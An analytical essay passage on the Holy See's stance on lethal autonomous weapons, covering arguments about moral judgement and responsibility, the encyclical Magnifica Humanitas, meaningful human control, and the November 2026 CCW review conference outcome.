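In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow defended a more modest requirement, that people at war must acknowledge the humanity of those they attack, and argued that delegating the killing to a machine may fail to meet it. A gun crew can meet it without seeing anyone's face, because its members know they are firing at people. Sparrow also thought the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than its critics had admitted.

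The claim that machines only calculate has held up only in part. When the mission wrote in 2015 and 2016 that interpretation "is not programmable", it had in mind programs that follow rules. Systems trained on examples now apply vague instructions to cases their makers never foresaw, often quite sensibly. If moral judgement were only the skill of interpreting a situation, the argument would be getting weaker every year.

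Lambert had anticipated this, arguing that a machine that passed every test of human intelligence would still be only a good imitation of a person. Balestrero used Francis's distinction between choosing among options, which a machine can do, and deciding, which only a person can do and which includes weighing values and duties as well as outcomes. Leo seems to hold the same position, judging by the remark "machines are tools, not persons", which Constantin (2026) used as a headline in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*. Catholic commentators have mostly agreed. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, objects that a machine has no conscience or understanding of human dignity, and Word on Fire holds that it cannot carry the moral weight that a human operator brings to lethal force.

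On this view, nothing a machine does could count as evidence of conscience. Technical progress therefore can't refute it, but the view won't persuade anyone who thinks human judgement is itself a kind of computation. The weaker claim that nobody today knows how to put a machine on trial, or what it would mean for one to answer for a death, should be enough for diplomacy.

### The commander who has already judged

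An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon has made a decision. He has studied the area, chosen the weapon and judged that the attack is lawful, and he remains answerable for it. On this account, the machine carries out a human judgement, as a torpedo does, and nobody has delegated anything.

In his earlier article *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war, and that this requirement can no longer be met as machines become more autonomous. The programmers are poor candidates for blame if they warned of the system's limits and could not foresee its choices. Holding the officer responsible seems unfair if his orders did not determine what the machine attacked. No one can punish the machine, because it does not suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

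The mission's legal maxim contradicts him, since it makes the officer responsible whatever the machine does. A state could adopt that rule. Officers who used an unpredictable weapon would then be accepting a known risk, and holding them responsible would be no more unfair than holding the owner of a dangerous animal liable for its bites. But the rule only determines who is liable for a death. It doesn't show that anyone judged the killing beforehand, as the argument from moral judgement requires.

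The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* says that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike. How much this matters depends on the mission. An officer who fires a homing missile at a tank column he has just identified has judged that attack. If he sends a drone to patrol a city for a week and strike anyone who fits a profile, he has approved a policy, and nobody has judged the individual deaths. Many missions would fall between these two cases, and the Holy See has not said how much of the outcome the officer must judge himself.

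### Three requirements in the encyclical

Leo turns the argument into rules in nos. 199 and 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. No. 200 contains three "non-negotiable requirements":

- People must be able to retrace and reconstruct the decisions of every system used in war, so that no one can shift the blame onto "the machine". No. 199 extends the chain of responsibility to those who design, train, authorise and use the technology.
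- Nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". It must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".
- States must establish a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

The rule on tracing decisions applies to all military systems, including software that only recommends targets. The word "automated" in the rule on lethal force is broader than "autonomous". Lambert calls a machine automatic if it gives a fixed, predictable response to a known stimulus, and autonomous only if its behaviour is partly unpredictable. Under his definitions, the encyclical forbids handing lethal decisions to either kind of machine.

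### Meaningful human control and four test cases

Diplomats use the term "meaningful human control" for the demand that people understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The Holy See (2025) told the United Nations that such control is a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability. Its diplomats have also spoken of "involvement", "oversight" and "supervision", and Balestrero asked the GGE in 2024 for a clearer understanding of its terms. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the states' draft uses "context appropriate human judgment and control".

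CCW GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (2025) would have users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and it would need an off switch or a way to disable itself. Lambert also wants people to control how the machine is programmed and what it learns. Balthasar's *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* (2026) argues that oversight must cover a weapon's whole life, not only the moment of attack.

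An operator could satisfy all of these conditions without judging any particular killing. The mission concluded in 2015 that its proposed prohibition targeted lethal weapons that might escape effective control, not autonomy as such. Testing for effective control can give a different answer from testing whether a person made the decision to kill.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, perhaps decades after the soldier who laid it has died. The Catholic Spirit's report on Jurkovič's speech calls the landmine the first autonomous weapon, but under Lambert's definitions it is only automatic. It still fails both tests, because nobody judges the person who steps on it and nobody can switch it off. The mission's 2015 paper expressly extends its prohibition to automatic weapons that may escape control. The Holy See is also a party to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.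 The case of mines that only a vehicle can set off is less clear, and neither the mission's papers nor the encyclical discusses them.

Ships' anti-missile guns, such as the American Phalanx, track incoming missiles by radar and can fire by themselves, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Nobody is inside a missile, so firing at one is not a decision to kill, and the moral argument hardly applies. The absolute prohibition proposed in the November 2026 paper is consistent with this, since it covers systems that target human beings or will foreseeably cause accidental casualties. The Holy See has also backed a ban on systems that work "without human control or supervision", but sailors supervise these guns.

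Accidents are still possible. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. If a similar gun defended a city and dropped shell fragments on it, the gun might well come under the clause on accidental casualties. The mission's papers of 2015 and 2016 do not mention defensive guns.

Suppose an operator picks out a tank on her screen and orders a drone to attack it, and jamming then cuts the radio link. The drone flies the last few hundred metres alone, guided by its camera. A person chose the target, as the argument from moral judgement requires, but the attack doesn't meet the conditions for control that the mission set out in 2016, because the operator can no longer stop it if a bus pulls up beside the tank. Yet gunners can't recall a shell either, and a rule that every attack must be stoppable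 until the moment of impact would forbid most artillery. The Holy See would presumably tolerate a short period without control before impact, but it hasn't said how short.

If the link fails before the operator has chosen a target and the drone then searches for one, the drone fails both tests. The states' draft would allow a drone that disabled itself instead. Armies have an obvious reason to want drones that keep searching, because otherwise an enemy could defeat every drone with a jammer.

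Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts must examine every target independently. The kind of system Abraham described is not a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) under the usual definition, because a person approves each strike, so a treaty limited to LAWS would not cover it.

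The moral argument applies fully when an operator has no time to weigh the evidence, because she then gives formal approval but exercises very little judgement. Lambert allows a machine to advise a commander but not to impose a decision, and the mission warned in 2015 of leaders so dazzled by their machines that they decide "not to decide anymore". Leo comes closest to a rule. He says in no. 199 that speed should never be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions in war, and "self-aware" control in no. 200 must mean at least that the operator knows what she is approving and why. He sets no minimum time, and a fixed number of seconds would be a poor measure because a clear case takes less thought than a doubtful one. A better test would be whether operators ever reject what the machine proposes, and whether they have the information and authority to do so.

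## Ban, moratorium or treaty: what the Holy See has asked for and what states agreed

Vatican speakers have asked for bans, moratoriums and treaties at different times, while the United States has preferred a code of conduct. A ban forbids a weapon permanently. A moratorium stops its development or use for a time, usually while states negotiate, and may be only a promise. A binding treaty can prohibit some systems and regulate the others, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. A code of conduct describes good practice, but a state that ignores it breaks no law.

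### From a ban to a moratorium and a treaty

The Vatican's diplomats first asked for a ban. Tomasi set out the objections in 2014, and the Geneva mission called for a prohibition in its papers of 2015 and 2016. On 22 November 2018, Jurkovič asked the treaty's parties for a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit LAWS before they became "the reality of tomorrow's warfare", according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018).

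The CCW has only once banned a weapon before its use became widespread, when Protocol IV outlawed blinding lasers. The ICRC cites that ban as evidence that early action works. But armies lose little by giving up lasers designed to blind people, while several expect a great deal from autonomy.

By the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, the Holy See was asking for a binding treaty and, until states concluded one, a moratorium on development and use. Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Geneva mission, made both requests at the conference on 15 December, Zengarini reports in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*. The Holy See also submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

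The Holy See also proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence, in which all states would have the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". This is almost the wording of Article IV of the NPT, a treaty that offers countries help with civilian nuclear energy and requires most of them to renounce nuclear weapons. The Vatican's diplomats were probably trying to reassure poorer countries that arms control would not deprive them of civilian technology. InfoVaticana says the organisation would supervise the development of autonomous weapons, but a body can share information without having the power to inspect, and Zengarini mentions no such power.

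The conference agreed to none of this. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) lists Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty.

Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, took the same requests to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2023. He asked for talks on a binding pact, a moratorium on autonomous weapons "pending the conclusion of negotiations" and an AI organisation, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*. Balestrero repeated the legal demands in Geneva on 26 August 2024, calling for a "solid legally binding instrument" and an immediate moratorium on development and use, according to National Catholic Register's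 *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024). He also complained that battlefields were becoming testing grounds for new weapons.

The Holy See's New York mission has backed a deadline for a treaty. In 2024 the Holy See supported UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for states to conclude a treaty by 2026 prohibiting systems "that function without human control or oversight". In May 2025 it supported a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026, without that qualification. The Holy See Mission (2025) did the same on 24 October and added that all states "must refrain from developing or employing them" in the meantime, which amounts to a moratorium. Leaving out the qualification may have changed little, because the Geneva mission's 2016 definition already limited "LAWS" to weapons without human supervision.

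### Where the popes ask for more

At the G7 summit in June 2024, Francis asked leaders to reconsider developing autonomous weapons and to ban the use of the entire category. National Catholic Register notes that he made a similar call at an AI ethics conference in July.

Leo's World Day of Peace message, published in December 2025, criticised political and military leaders for shirking responsibility as machines take over decisions about life and death. The message was more a condemnation than a legal demand. On 30 October 2026 he was more specific, encouraging the states due to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", as quoted in Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026). ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026) confirms the date.

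Both popes therefore wanted a wider prohibition than the one the Holy See's diplomats proposed in Geneva three weeks after Leo's appeal. The diplomats proposed prohibiting only some systems, but they asked for more on timing, since their moratorium would start at once and apply to development as well as use. The two positions are compatible, because Leo spoke of steps toward a ban and a treaty that prohibited the worst systems could be one. The diplomats also have to find wording that Russia and the United States might sign, which a pope does not need to do when he states a goal.

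### The paper of November 2026 and a crewed tank

The Holy See's working paper for the Seventh Review Conference has the date 19 November, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). Catholic Culture quotes its central request. The Holy See again asks for a moratorium covering both development and use, "with a clear and specific prohibition" on two groups of LAWS:

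- systems that "target human beings";
- systems "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

The word "with" leaves it unclear whether the prohibition belongs to the moratorium or to the later treaty. A moratorium on all LAWS would already cover both groups, so a separate prohibition makes sense only if it is meant to outlast the moratorium. InfoVaticana also interprets the request as an immediate halt while states negotiate, followed by a treaty that prohibits the two groups and regulates everything else. Catholic World Report likewise describes a moratorium until there is a binding agreement to regulate and control these weapons. The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an AI organisation.

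The two prohibitions are harder to apply than they look. Suppose an army sends out a drone that searches open country for enemy tanks and attacks any it finds. Its software recognises tanks by their shape and heat but has no model of a human being. Three or four soldiers sit inside each tank, and a hit will probably kill them.

On a narrow reading, the drone targets a vehicle, so the first prohibition doesn't apply. The second doesn't seem to apply either. The army expects the crew to die, but their deaths are not accidental, since killing or disabling the crew is part of destroying a tank. The treaty would then allow the drone, subject to regulation, although the drone predictably kills people whom nobody has judged individually. Yet the treaty might prohibit a drone that targets empty radar trucks if it could hurt a passing mechanic.

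On a broad reading, anyone who attacks an occupied tank targets the people in it. This fits the moral argument much better, because the crew die whether the software was looking for a tank or for people. But it would also prohibit autonomous attacks on crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, leaving little to regulate beyond weapons aimed at missiles, drones and unoccupied equipment. Many governments that favour a treaty would probably not go that far. Since 2021 the Red Cross has wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but to regulate those aimed at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Diplomats used to that distinction would probably read the Holy See's phrase in the narrow sense.

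The word "accidental" is a problem even apart from the question of the crew. Humanitarian law allows incidental civilian deaths that are not excessive compared with the military gain, so a rule that prohibited a system because one civilian death was expected would be far stricter than existing law. The expected harm also depends on where the system is used. The same drone might endanger nobody in a desert and dozens of people in a town, and the treaty would have to specify whether it prohibits the drone or only its use in the town.

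### The conference of November 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the UN's transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting (2026). States therefore arrived in Geneva on 16 November having agreed on a set of elements for an instrument, but not on what kind of instrument it should be. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

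Support was broad, and midway through the week Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch's count in May was higher, at 130 states, probably because it includes governments that are outside the CCW or were silent in Geneva.

The most detailed account of the week is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, which advocates a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but news agencies confirm the main outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

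Supporters kept offering weaker wording. On Friday they proposed a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

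States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the talks ended after four in the morning. Under the previous mandate, which the CCW (2025) restated, the experts were to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument", so governments have moved from writing parts of a text to writing the text itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that people could see the glass as half empty. Her description is generous given how little the wording changed, but a draft with a deadline is more useful to treaty supporters than another open-ended discussion.

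The Holy See got neither a moratorium nor a ban. Its New York mission had endorsed 2026 as the date for a treaty, but the year will pass without one.

### The American and Russian objections

Russia gave the conference a procedural reason. Løvold reports that delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. In September, Russia's delegate had asked for work in a "constructive and non-politicized manner" and wanted observer groups not to accuse states, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). In earlier Geneva papers, Russia gave a more substantial reason, arguing that existing humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and needs no adaptation.

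The United States has also relied on existing law. In a 2018 working paper it argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, and in December 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct in place of a treaty. Its military directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so Washington can say it already accepts the principle. More recently, it has emphasized speed. Crux (2026) quotes a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning".

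Some governments also fear that a treaty would restrain them while enemies or armed groups built the weapons anyway, as The Star noted in 2023. This is the strongest objection, because outsiders cannot easily verify whether a drone's software waits for a human command. The argument that existing law is enough is weaker, because the law requires proportionate attacks but does not specify how much a commander must know about a target that software will choose hours later. Even the two powers implicitly conceded that the law is not entirely clear when they favored language in November about "codifying" and "clarifying" it.

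### Did the Holy See influence the result?

No public evidence links a Vatican text to a change in any draft or vote. The working paper is dated Thursday 19 November, when the negotiating text was already full of brackets, so it could hardly have affected the opening positions. Leo's appeal came earlier, but Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate.

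The Holy See was also absent from some of the drafting groups. It was not one of the seven countries behind the November proposal. In 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on behalf of 44 states, and the Holy See is not on the published list (CCW, 2025). The Holy See often stays out of coalitions of governments, so its absence doesn't imply disagreement, but it makes its contribution hard to find.

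Papal influence may help explain why six of the seven sponsors in November were countries with a long Catholic tradition, but the sponsors also had reasons of their own. The 44 states behind the 2025 paper included Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Thailand, which are not traditionally Catholic. Human Rights Watch urged undecided governments in May to take the Vatican's view into account, but that doesn't show that any of them did.

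It is easier to trace how others influenced the Holy See than how it influenced them. The New York mission took its deadline and much of its wording from Guterres. The Geneva mission sought a total ban in 2018 but later moved to prohibiting some systems and regulating others, an approach the Red Cross and many states already favoured. Its 2026 paper starts from the experts' September report. As a full party to the CCW, the Holy See could have blocked the final decision but did not.

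The Holy See could still have a slower effect. Papal ambassadors talk to governments in private, and a pope gets more attention than a disarmament delegate. ABC News mentioned Pope Leo when it explained who wanted quick action. But the Red Cross, the UN and campaigners gave governments similar advice, so even a minister who changed course might not know whether the pope had made the difference.

### Leaving the convention

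Løvold concluded that states serious about protections against these weapons would "have to pursue them elsewhere". After the failure of 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, had already called an external process the only remaining way to make real progress. Before the 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots also raised the CCW's long-standing difficulty with consensus. Supporters could negotiate in the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, or hold a conference of willing states, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

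A treaty made that way could be stronger and agreed sooner, but it would probably lack the United States, Russia and Israel, which oppose binding rules, according to an AFP report on Geo News. It might still put pressure on them, because a ban can stigmatize a weapon and discourage companies from making it. But such pressure did not keep Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states in the mine treaty, which they have left since 2025 for fear of Russia. The Holy See Mission called their withdrawals a grave concern.

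Before November, even supporters of a treaty mostly wanted to try the CCW first. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had called the review conference "the clearest path available". In 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution that asked the CCW's parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The new mandate lets cautious governments keep arguing for trying the CCW first until 2028.

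The Holy See has not publicly said whether negotiations should stay in the CCW or move elsewhere. It has addressed its working papers to the CCW, and Leo directed his October appeal to the states meeting there. In 2024 the Holy See welcomed a conference that Austria had held in Vienna, outside the CCW, and praised its attention to ethics, but did not propose it as a replacement. Its past conduct is a better guide, and suggests that it might join a treaty negotiated elsewhere. It joined the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, all of which governments negotiated outside the bodies where the major military powers could block them.
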